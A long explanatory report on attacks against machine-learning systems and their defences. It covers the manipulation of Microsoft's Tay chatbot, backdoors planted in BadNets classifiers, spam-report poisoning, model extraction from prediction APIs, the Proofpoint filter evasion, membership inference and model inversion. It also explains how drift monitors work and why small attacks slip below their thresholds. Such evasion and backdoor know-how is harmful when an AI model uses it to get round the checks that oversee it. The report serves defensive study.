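On March 23, 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that wrote like a young American woman. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* quotes a promise from Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that by the next morning the bot had answered users' questions with racist and sexist messages, denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch, after it had posted more than 96,000 messages.

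Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, cited Tay as an example of what can happen when a system that learns from the public receives malicious input meant to "poison" it. Poisoning explains at most part of what happened. Many of the worst posts appeared because Tay obeyed users who told it to repeat after them. A program can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it, so these users may have exploited a feature without corrupting any data. Outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft had built the feature in or Tay had learned it.

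Other posts did not repeat what users had written. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. The reply may have come from what users taught the bot that day or from the material Microsoft used to build it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as parroting users at first and later producing such posts itself, which would fit poisoning but does not prove it.

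Microsoft's explanations do not settle whether Tay learned from the abuse or merely repeated it. A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft's public apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. If Tay did learn as it went along, Microsoft could not test each new version before the public saw it, unlike the operator of a spam filter that retrains at intervals.

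### A backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier

Training a large neural network could take weeks on many processors, so companies often paid a cloud provider to do it, or downloaded a trained model and adapted it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what a dishonest supplier could do. In its scenario, the customer specifies the network's structure and the supplier returns the trained parameters. The customer accepts the model only if it is accurate enough on test data the supplier has never seen.

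The 2017 paper BadNets first describes an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers copied some of the training images, added a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the originals are always dark, and gave the copies a false label. Then they trained the network on both the originals and the copies. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. On ordinary images, the network's error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on the originals. On images with the extra pixel, it gave the false label at least 99.91 percent of the time. The attack still worked when altered copies made up only 10 percent of the training data.

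The researchers then planted backdoors in a system that finds and classifies American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The trigger, a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a Post-it note, was meant to make the system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
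|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked only average accuracy would probably accept any of these models. A more careful customer might notice that accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 percentage points, but would need a model without a backdoor for comparison. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the backdoored system labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

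Adapting a downloaded model to a new task did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a network trained to misread any American traffic sign that carried the trigger, and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9 percent accurate on ordinary signs, slightly better than the 72.7 percent of a network adapted from a model without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy dropped to 61.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the other network. The researchers strengthened the effect by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger before handing the model over for retraining. One version cut accuracy with the trigger to 45.1 percent, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3 percent.

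The attacker in these experiments has far more power than a spammer, because he runs the training and can change its settings, as the researchers sometimes had to do with the digits. The results therefore apply more directly to companies that outsourced training or used downloaded models. Gu and his co-authors found that people often obtained such models in ways that would have let an attacker substitute a backdoored one. The experiments do not show that Gmail users could plant a backdoor by filing reports.

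### Checks before a retrained model went live

Bursztein's first recommendation was to keep a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A company can cap the number of reports it accepts from each user, or give each additional report less weight.

Suppose users have filed 1,000 reports on emails with a certain pattern, 900 of them "spam" and 100 "not spam". Twenty accounts then each add 100 false "not spam" reports. The table shows the effect with and without a cap of five reports per account, assuming no honest user has filed more than five.

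| Attacking accounts | Cap per account | False reports counted | Share of reports marked "spam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 90% |
| 20 | None | 2,000 | 30% |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 82% |
| 160 | 5 | 800 | 50% |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 30% |

In a naive Bayes filter whose training data otherwise contains equal and much larger amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the pattern would add about 2.2 to an email's spam score before the attack. After the uncapped attack, it would subtract 0.8, helping the email get through. With the cap, it would still add 1.5.

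The cap stops working if the attacker has enough accounts. With 160 he can split the reports evenly, and with 400 he does as much damage as 20 accounts did without a cap. Ramachandran and colleagues had flagged 1.1 million suspect accounts at one provider, so 400 would not have been hard to find. A cap also discards honest data, because a few users file many reports. A provider can instead give more weight to users whose earlier reports were reliable, but an attacker can earn that trust and abuse it later.

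Attenberg and colleagues tried to limit the effect of false reports to the accounts that filed them. Their filter adds a set of weights learned from everyone to a set learned from each user. If one user keeps marking a certain kind of spam as legitimate, that user's personal weights absorb much of the effect. They tested the filter on a public email collection, with 20 or 40 percent of users labeling their mail at random. The filter got worse, but with enough memory it outperformed a single shared filter. They did not test it against hundreds of accounts coordinating to mark one spam campaign as legitimate, as Gmail's attackers did.

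A company can also test whether a piece of training data makes its model worse. Nelson and colleagues called their method Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains one spam filter on 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email being tested, then compares how many of 50 other emails each gets wrong. It does this with five different samples and averages the results. Each dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones.

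RONI failed against the attack on a competitor's bid because that attack affects one future email, and the samples may contain nothing like it. The method also requires a lot of computation for a provider with millions of reports a day, since testing one email takes up to ten small training runs.

Before using the new model, the company can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on its answers, and see where their answers differ. Bursztein calls this a "dark launch". If the attackers' emails are common, staff should notice many messages that only the old model classifies as spam, although they still have to work out whether an attack or a legitimate change is responsible. A patient attacker can keep the difference small by shifting the boundary slightly at each retraining, because the old model already contains his earlier changes. The practitioner writing for O'Reilly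 recommended comparing against a simpler benchmark model built from trusted data. A fixed benchmark would reveal the accumulated shift, but for email it would quickly go out of date.

Bursztein's last check is a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content that a new model must classify correctly before release. User reports cannot change its labels, so it can reveal gradual damage that a comparison with the previous model would miss. But it covers only what staff have put in it, and a new spam campaign may not resemble anything in it.

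A well-made backdoor could pass all of these checks. Limits on user reports do not help if the supplier of the model planted the backdoor. A golden dataset will not include the trigger unless the staff know what it is, and old and new models may give the same outputs on all live traffic until the attacker uses it. RONI screens for data that lowers accuracy, but in one of the digit experiments the backdoored network had a slightly lower error rate on ordinary images than the clean one, 0.48 percent against 0.50 percent. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign networks that responded only to the trigger, but they did so by comparing the network's activity on images with and without it. A customer who does not know the trigger cannot make that comparison.

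## How could a model be copied, or its training data exposed, through its predictions?

An attacker who cannot influence a model's training can still collect enough of its predictions to copy the model or find out whose records the owner used to train it. In 2016 researchers copied models on Amazon's and BigML's services, in one case with 650 queries. In 2019 two security testers copied part of Proofpoint's email filter using scores that the product added to emails.

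### What a probability gives away

A label shows only on which side of the threshold an input falls. A probability also shows how far from the threshold it is, and in a logistic regression model that distance is a plain sum. With two features, the model has three parameters: a weight for each feature, w₁ and w₂, and a bias b, which is the score when both features are zero. Taking the log-odds of the returned probability p undoes the logistic function and leaves the sum:

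log [p / (1 − p)] = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Suppose an attacker sends the input (0,0) and the model returns 0.269. The log-odds are −1, and both features are zero, so b = −1. He sends (1,0) and gets 0.5, whose log-odds are 0. Since w₁ + b = 0, w₁ is 1. Finally he sends (0,1) and gets 0.731, whose log-odds are 1, so w₂ is 2. He now has the whole model and can work out, without paying for another query, that (1,1) would return 0.881. If the service had returned only labels, "no" for (0,0) and "yes" for (0,1), he could infer only that b is negative and that w₂ is large enough to outweigh it.

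A model with d features has d weights and a bias, so an attacker can recover it with d + 1 queries if the resulting equations are linearly independent. Randomly chosen inputs almost always meet this condition, so the attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in a single batch. For a classifier with 1,000 features, 1,001 answers give the attacker white-box access and the ability to compute exactly which small changes to an input will evade the classifier.

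Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) on two-class models they had trained on public data sets. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same probabilities as the originals to within one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. That cost does not depend on how much data the owner used to train the model. Google and BigML let model owners charge others for predictions, so anyone who wanted more than d + 1 predictions could save money by stealing the model first.

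### Copying models on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and his co-authors then attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on two live services. Every copy in the table agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested. They told the companies about the results in February 2016.

| Service | Kind of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
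| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records, to predict income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on how Americans like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Most of the time went on waiting for the services to answer. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the census model cost 15 cents.

Copying the census model took more work than simple equation-solving because Amazon, by default, sorted each numeric feature into bins, such as age bands, and gave every bin its own weight. The attackers first had to find the edges of the bins by changing a value gradually until the returned probability jumped. Because Amazon put an equal share of the training data in each bin, the edges also revealed how the training data were distributed. The attackers could then fill in one feature at a time and solve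 for its weight alone, because Amazon accepted incomplete queries and treated missing features as zero.

Decision trees need a different method because their confidence values do not vary smoothly with the input, so there are no equations to solve. A tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a loan exceeds a certain amount, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, with a label and a confidence value. Different leaves often have different confidence values, so an attacker can use the value to recognise the leaf. In the credit model, only two of the 26 leaves shared both a label and a confidence value. The attacker changes one feature until the confidence changes, which reveals the threshold of a test, and then explores the new leaf in the same way. BigML also accepted incomplete queries and returned the answer for the point in the tree where the missing feature was needed.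 This let Tramèr and his co-authors map the tree from the top down, which reduced the number of queries needed for the credit model from 1,722 to 1,150.

These experiments show that such attacks were possible on the services, but not that anyone had used one against a paying customer. The models were also small. The attackers could look up what kind of model each service used, and BigML published the names and ranges of the features. Where Amazon's documentation left out details, Tramèr and his co-authors guessed them, tried to extract the model, and checked whether the copy's predictions matched the original's.

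### Neural networks and substitute models

A neural network's answers also give equations, but these are nonlinear and no formula solves them exactly. An attacker instead searches for parameters that reproduce the answers, much as a developer trains a network. In one test, Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters. A copy based on 1,112 queries agreed with the original on 98.17 percent of test inputs, and one based on 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96 percent.

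Against larger networks, or when the service returns only labels, an attacker can use the iterative method that Papernot and colleagues tried on MetaMind, in which the target labels a few seed inputs and each round of training a substitute produces new queries from the old ones:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x))

F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave to x, and λ is the step size, 0.1 in the experiment on MetaMind. The gradient shows the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, which is where the attacker most needs the target's labels. The substitute built from MNIST images was 24.86 percent accurate after training on the seeds alone, 65.38 percent after two rounds and 80.36 percent after four. Two further rounds quadrupled the number of queries but added less than a percentage point.

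The attacker does not need to know the target's design. When Papernot and his co-authors tried substitute models with different numbers, sizes and types of layers, most produced adversarial images that fooled the target, though some did clearly worse than others. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute that was 60.12 percent accurate worked at least as well for evasion as two that reached 71.42 percent.

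A rough substitute is enough for evasion, but a competitor who wants to resell the predictions needs something closer to the exact copies made of models on Amazon and BigML.

### The scores in Proofpoint's emails

Proofpoint's Email Protection, which filtered mail for companies, recorded details of how it had scored each message in a header, a block of technical information that most recipients never look at. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, who according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* worked at the firm Silent Break Security, realised that anyone who collected these emails would have training data already labelled with Proofpoint's scores. They presented their attack at the security conference DerbyCon on September 7, 2019. The abstract of their talk, in InfoconDB's *42* (2019), is about how red teams, the testers whom companies hire to simulate attacks, could use machine learning.

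Pearce and Landers (2019) published the scored data sets in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, along with code that trains a "copy-cat model" on them. An attacker can use the copy to find out which words earn a good score and write an email accordingly, without sending Proofpoint any test messages at this stage. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the two researchers used what they learned to write malicious emails that the live system did not detect.

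An outside attacker also needs a way to see the scores. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that he could get them by writing to an address that did not exist. If the customer had not set the product to reject such mail, the message passed through the filter to the customer's own mail server, which returned it as undeliverable with Proofpoint's header attached. The scores in that header let the attacker use the email filter as an unintended prediction API.

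Proofpoint objected that the score the researchers had copied, "mlxlogscore", was an interim value inside one engine, and that the product did not use it directly to block spam. The company said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It also said most customers used an additional, newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so scores collected in bulk would not reveal how that engine would treat the next message. It added that other parts of the product dealt with viruses and malware.

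The last two engines matter most, because an email that passes one engine may still fail another. The five-minute updates are weaker evidence. They make any copy out of date, but Proofpoint did not publish how much the scores of ordinary words changed between updates, and an attacker who can still get bounced messages can collect new scores. The two accounts also conflict, because AVID describes a score that decides whether the product labels an email as spam, while Proofpoint describes one that does not. Proofpoint knows its own product better, but it did not publish a test showing how many of the crafted emails its other engines would have stopped.

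MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, published the flaw as CVE-2019-20634 on March 30, 2020. The entry lists its severity as 3.7 out of 10, or "low", the same figure Proofpoint gave in its reply. The rating assumes a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on the system's integrity. It therefore covers the leak of the scores but not the harm from any malicious emails the leak might help to deliver, although the entry describes delivering such emails as the attacker's goal.

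Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to invalid addresses. They could also remove the header, which the company said had "no impact on product effectiveness". The header had put customers at risk without benefiting them, except for those who used its scores in other software.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference requires an attacker to already have a person's record. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that the record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

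The attack works because many models overfit, meaning that they do better on their training data than on new data of the same kind. They also tend to be more confident about records from training. An attacker cannot tell by looking at a single answer whether its confidence is unusual, so Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to judge it. Their method has four steps:

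1. The attacker collects or invents data similar to the target's training data and uses it to train several "shadow models", preferably on the same commercial service as the target.
2. He queries each shadow model with records from its own training data and with an equal number of other records. Since he trained the shadow models, he can mark every answer "in" or "out".
3. He trains an attack model, which is a classifier that takes an answer as its input and predicts "in" or "out".
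4. He sends the record he is interested in to the target and runs the answer through the attack model.

Shokri and his co-authors tried this attack on models they had trained with Google's and Amazon's services. They used 10,000 shopping histories, each listing which of 600 products a person had bought, and the models sorted shoppers into 100 types. Half the records in the test came from the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. The attack's median precision across the types, meaning the share of records it marked as training data that really were, was 94 percent on Google's service and 74 percent on Amazon's. It missed almost none of the training records.

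In practice, an attacker would rarely face an even split between members and outsiders. With a precision of 94 percent in this test, the attack wrongly marks about 6 of every 100 outsiders as "in". If only one in 100 of the people he checked were in the training data, about 14 percent of those marked "in" would be real members. That would still be much better than chance, but weak evidence that a particular person has a disease.

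The attack's success also varied widely between models. When Google's service sorted the same shoppers into two types instead of 100, the model was 98.4 percent accurate on new data and the attack's precision fell to 50.5 percent, no better than guessing. The attack also failed on census records. Its precision reached 65.7 percent on records of hospital stays in Texas, which included diagnoses such as schizophrenia. Models with many classes return more numbers for the attacker to use, and in these tests they also overfitted more. Overfitting was not the only factor, because Google's 100-type model leaked more than one of Amazon's that overfitted more. Customers could not look inside either service to find out why.

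An attacker without similar data can search for inputs that the target classifies with high confidence and train shadow models on those. On Google's shopping model this gave a precision of 89.6 percent, but the attack now missed almost half of the real members. Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 synthetic records at an average of 156 queries each, or nearly 4.7 million queries, which would cost about $2,340 at Google's minimum price. A service should notice that many queries far more easily than the few hundred needed to copy a linear model. An attacker with good statistics about the population needs to send the target only one query per person. *ML-Leaks* (2018) later reduced the preparation by using a single shadow model, and showed that the attack also worked when the attacker knew less.

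### Reconstructing a face

In model inversion, the attacker starts without a data record, picks a class and searches for the input that the model rates as most likely to belong to it. In a face-recognition model each class is one person, so the search can produce a recognisable face. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated this in 2015 on a model trained with pictures of 40 people. When they had only the model's answers, they needed about 20,600 queries per face.

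Tramèr and his co-authors found it more efficient to steal the model first. They copied it with 41,216 queries, ran the search on the copy and recovered all 40 faces, which looked the same as those recovered from the original. Running the search directly through the API would have taken around 800,000 queries.

Model inversion is less alarming for other kinds of models. When Shokri and his co-authors applied it to a classifier of everyday objects, they got unrecognisable blurs that at best vaguely resembled an average of all trucks. Inversion produces what is typical of a class, so it identifies someone only when the class consists of one person. It does not recover actual pictures from the training data or show whether a particular picture was there.

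### Rounding or hiding the scores

A service can change what it returns more easily than it can change its model. Bursztein advised companies to withhold confidence values, and Tramèr and his co-authors measured how well this would prevent copying. When they had only labels, they repeatedly trained a copy, looked for the inputs it classified with the least confidence, and queried the original model with those. The table gives averages over several data sets, and the networks in the last row are small.

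| Target | Queries with probabilities | Agreement | Queries with labels only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, more than two classes | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Hiding the probabilities made copying 20 to 100 times as expensive, but even the 108,200 queries would have cost less than $11 at Amazon's price. The researchers doubted that a customer would save money by copying a network this way instead of paying for predictions. A higher price is less likely to deter a spammer or an intruder, who has more to gain from a copy than a customer does.

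Rounding confidence values is less inconvenient for honest customers than returning only labels, but it also protects the model less. BigML already rounded to five decimal places, which had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less exact, although they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. It did more to protect some decision trees, because more leaves then shared the same confidence value.

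Neither measure did much against membership inference unless the service hid the probabilities completely. In the tests by Shokri and his co-authors, half of the records came from the model's training data, so an attack accuracy of 50 percent would be no better than guessing.

| Defence | Shopping model: accuracy | Shopping model: attack accuracy | Hospital model: accuracy | Hospital model: attack accuracy |
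|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal place | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Label only | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularisation | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

The attack still worked with only labels because the models made different mistakes on records they had trained on than on new ones. Regularisation, in the last two rows, changes the training by penalising large parameters, which discourages a model from fitting the details of individual records. A moderate amount made both models more accurate and reduced leakage, so an owner has no reason to leave it out. Strong regularisation nearly stopped the attack but ruined the hospital model's accuracy. Regularisation does not protect against copying, since a logistic model with smaller weights still has d + 1 unknowns.

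If the service returns only labels, customers who need probabilities, for instance to set their own threshold for blocking mail, no longer get them. Attackers can still use a substitute model to evade the service's model.

### Training with differential privacy

Rounding and regularisation reduce leaks by an amount that the owner can only measure by trying known attacks. Differential privacy instead sets a limit on what any attack can learn about one record. A training process M, which includes some randomness, satisfies it if the following holds for any two data sets d and d′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible results:

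Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy requires that training produce any given model with almost the same probability whether or not a person's record is in the data. A smaller ε requires the two probabilities to be closer, and δ allows a tiny chance that this limit fails. One method, DP-SGD, adds random noise to each step of training.

Bursztein recommended a different method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, divided the sensitive data into 250 separate parts and trained a "teacher" model on each. To label a new input, every teacher votes, the system adds random noise to each label's count, and the label with the highest total wins. Each person's record is in only one part, so removing it can change at most one vote. In their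 experiments the noise averaged 20 votes. That would seldom change the result if 200 teachers read a digit as a 7 and 30 read it as a 1, but it would hide the effect of a single vote when the counts were close.

The votes alone are not safe to offer as a service, because each answer reveals a little information and the noise would have to grow with the number of queries until the answers were useless. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) adds that the vote does not protect against an attacker who can inspect the teachers' parameters, which may still contain details of the records. PATE therefore uses the teachers to label a limited number of public, non-sensitive inputs, trains a "student" model on them and deploys only the student. Customers can then query the student as often as they like, or inspect its parameters, without further loss of privacy.

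On MNIST, a student that received only 100 labels from the teachers was 98.00 percent accurate, compared with 99.18 percent for a model trained normally. Its ε was 2.04, so one record could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 7.7, apart from a δ of one in 100,000. DP-SGD had earlier reached 97 percent on the same task with an ε of 8. The results were weaker on photographs of house numbers. With 1,000 labels, the student reached 90.66 percent, against 92.80 percent without privacy, but ε was 8.19, which corresponds to a factor of about 3,600. With 500 labels, ε fell to 5.04 and accuracy to 82.72 percent. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn much less, but a factor of 3,600 would guarantee a patient little privacy.

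PATE also requires a lot of data. Using more teachers makes it easier to hide a single vote but leaves each teacher fewer records to learn from; individual teachers on MNIST were only 83.86 percent accurate. A later version of the method, described in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), still trains the student on public data. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) points out that a company without such data cannot use PATE as it stands. Where public data are available, PATE may be the better choice. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a comparison by Uniyal and colleagues that favoured PATE over DP-SGD at the same level of privacy.

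Bursztein called PATE the best-known defence against model stealing, a category in which he included membership inference. PATE defends against membership inference, but it does not stop an attacker from copying the student, the single model that replaces PATE's many teachers before customers send queries. Tramèr and his co-authors illustrated the difference with an extreme example. A training process that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, yet an attacker can still recover all the weights with d + 1 queries. Hiding the parameters would need another kind of noise, and they left open how much. They suspected that a service which returned the combined answer of many models would be harder to copy, but they did not test this, and PATE's customers query only the student. An owner who also wants to protect the model has to limit customers' queries or look for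 suspicious patterns in them, as the detector PRADA does.

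## How did tools monitor deployed models for drift, and would an attack have shown up?

A company that hosts a model can record every query and prediction. By the end of 2019, vendors sold software that checked these records for data drift and raised an alert when live inputs no longer resembled a baseline, usually the training data. They marketed the alerts mainly for detecting outdated models and broken data feeds. An attack that made up a large share of a model's traffic could also have triggered an alert. A smaller attack, such as the 650 queries that copied a model on Amazon's service, would normally have gone unnoticed among honest customers' queries.

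### From a logged request to an alert

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched SageMaker Model Monitor on December 3, 2019, for customers who hosted models on its SageMaker service. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe how it worked:

1. The server that runs the model saves requests and predictions to a file and uploads them to storage, in a separate folder for each hour.
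2. A scheduled job calculates statistics for each feature, such as its mean, its standard deviation and the share of missing values.
3. The job compares these statistics with a baseline that the customer has supplied.
4. If a difference exceeds a threshold, the job reports it to a general monitoring service, which can alert the staff.
5. Someone investigates, then repairs the data, retrains the model or decides that the change is harmless.

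The job ran at most once an hour, with a random delay of up to 20 minutes to keep customers' jobs from all starting at once. An input that arrived at the beginning of an hour could therefore wait 80 minutes for its analysis to begin. By then the model had already returned its prediction, so the system could warn about a series of bad inputs but not block any of them.

Summary statistics also discard most of what the server recorded. To track a mean, Model Monitor needs only a count and a running sum for each hour, which it can add up across machines or hours. Nigenda et al. call such a summary a sketch. It saves storage, but nobody can recover a single suspicious input from it. The system could also keep the original requests, and customers chose what share to record to control costs. A customer who recorded 1 percent of requests would, on average, record one of an attacker's 100 queries.

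The best sign that a model is failing is a drop in its accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires correct answers, which often come late. The monitoring company Fiddler gave the example of a lender that learns of a default months after approving the loan. Fiddler recommended watching substitutes, such as the model's scores, in the meantime. Model Monitor could also calculate accuracy if the customer attached an identifier to each request and later uploaded the correct answer with the same identifier. Until then, the customer could monitor only the inputs and predictions.

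Monitoring inputs alone cannot reveal every kind of failure, since concept drift may leave them unchanged. Attackers also make it harder to get the correct labels that would reveal such failures. A lender eventually finds out who repaid, but an antivirus vendor may never hear about malware that its product missed, and spammers can falsify the user reports that a mail provider relies on.

### Measuring the distance from a baseline

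A common measure of drift in a single feature is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For any value z, one can ask what share of the baseline data lies at or below z, and what share of the live data does. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, write it as follows, where F_p and F_q are the two running shares:

Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

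The population stability index instead divides the feature's values into bins and adds up a term for each bin:

PSI = Σ (live share − baseline share) × ln(live share / baseline share)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By custom, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large change.

Suppose a bank divides its applicants by income into four bins, each with a quarter of the training data. Later, after the model is deployed, the bins hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of applicants.

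| Bin | Baseline share | Live share | Term in the index | Gap between running shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 | 0 |

The index is 0.23, between the two customary thresholds, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.20. The first and last bins each changed by 15 percentage points, but the last adds almost twice as much to the index because the logarithm depends on the ratio of the shares. The last bin's share fell by a factor of 2.5, while the first bin's rose by a factor of only 1.6.

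The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic also has a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. With a million records in both the baseline and the live data, a gap of about 0.002 is significant at the 5 percent level. Almost any real traffic changes by that much, so a company that tested for significance would get alerts constantly. The customary thresholds for the index, by contrast, don't flag small changes however much data there is, so an attack that causes only small changes can go undetected.

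### What Google and Amazon checked

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google described their own system. They argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the quality of the data a model receives, since errors there can cancel out the benefit of a faster or more accurate algorithm. According to Nigenda and colleagues, every model in Google's system handled so much data that chance fluctuations hardly mattered. The system could therefore just check whether the distance between two distributions exceeded a threshold. Rabanser and colleagues noted that the data validation tools in TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, compared only summary statistics.

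Some Amazon customers' models received little traffic, so Model Monitor had to account for chance differences between the live data and the baseline. It combined a distance with a significance test to assess how likely it was that the live data came from a distribution within a chosen distance of the baseline. For numbers, it could compare means or use a variant of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For categories, such as a customer's country, it measured the largest change in any category's share. For the four income bins, that change is 0.15. The designers preferred these tests because a customer without statistical training could understand what the threshold meant.

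Model Monitor also applied simple rules to check whether each value had the right type and lay within the expected range, whether too many values were missing, and whether a column had appeared or disappeared. Researchers at Amazon had proposed treating such rules like unit tests, the automatic checks that programmers write for their code. Fast Forward Labs' *Two approaches for data validation in ML production* (2019) recommended the idea to companies that retrained on new data every day and wanted to stop "tainted data" from getting in by accident.

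None of the successes that Nigenda and his co-authors report involved an attacker. In one, a bank stopped requiring loan applicants to give their age, which the model had always received in training, and Model Monitor alerted the bank's staff to the missing values. In another, falling mortgage rates let people afford larger loans, so a model trained on older data rejected too many of them. Model Monitor detected this by comparing predictions with real outcomes. In the team's measurements, recording requests added less than 1 percent to processor and memory use.

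The researchers systematically tested the reliability of alarms only for bias, which they measured as a difference in outcomes between groups in a public set of census records. With about 200 records, the alarm was right more than 80 percent of the time when there was either no bias or a great deal of it. With about 2,000 records, it was almost always right. These results are encouraging for a change that affects a whole population, but the researchers did not test a change that affected a few records in a million. They mention adversaries only once, as a reason why fraud, spam and phishing models need frequent retraining. AWS (2019) did not mention attacks when it announced the product, and its example of drift was the effect of interest rates on home purchases.

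In December 2020 Amazon added a check that comes closer to what happened at Cylance, whose antivirus model gave too much weight to strings from a video game. The new check estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions, ranked the features, and compared the ranking with the one from the training data. It used a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain:

NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

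Here a(f) is a feature's importance in the training data, fᵢ is the feature that ranked i-th in training, and f′ᵢ is the one that ranks i-th in live traffic. An unchanged ranking scores 1, and Model Monitor raised an alert below 0.9. Suppose three features had importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in training. Swapping the first two lowers the score to 0.87, which triggers an alert, but swapping the last two lowers it only to 0.97, which does not.

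If many of a vendor's customers received files padded with the game's strings, those features might rise in the ranking, but a few padded files among millions would not change it. The method that Nigenda and colleagues describe for text has the same problem. It converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measures how similar that list is to those from the training data, and averages the similarity over an hour, so a handful of unusual emails has little effect on the average.

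AWS stopped accepting new customers for Model Monitor on July 30, 2026, according to its notice *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* and a list of AWS service changes from Classmethod (2026). Existing customers can continue to use the product, but AWS plans no new features. AWS recommends a set of open-source tools that calculate the population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for every feature.

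By default, one of the replacements alerts staff when more than 30 percent of features have drifted, and another does so when more than 5 percent have. An attacker who alters one feature out of 50 changes only 2 percent of them and stays below both limits. The second tool also lets customers name critical features whose drift alone triggers an alert, but they would need to know in advance which features an attacker would use.

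### Did monitoring companies sell drift alerts as security?

Fiddler launched its monitoring product during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to its announcement, drift alerts help customers decide when to retrain a model, and data checks find missing values, wrong types and numbers outside the expected range. The product also looked for outliers, individual inputs unlike those in the training data. An outlier detector could in principle find an attacker's input, but the announcement does not mention attacks. Its example was an honest loan applicant whom the model might wrongly reject because he was unusual.

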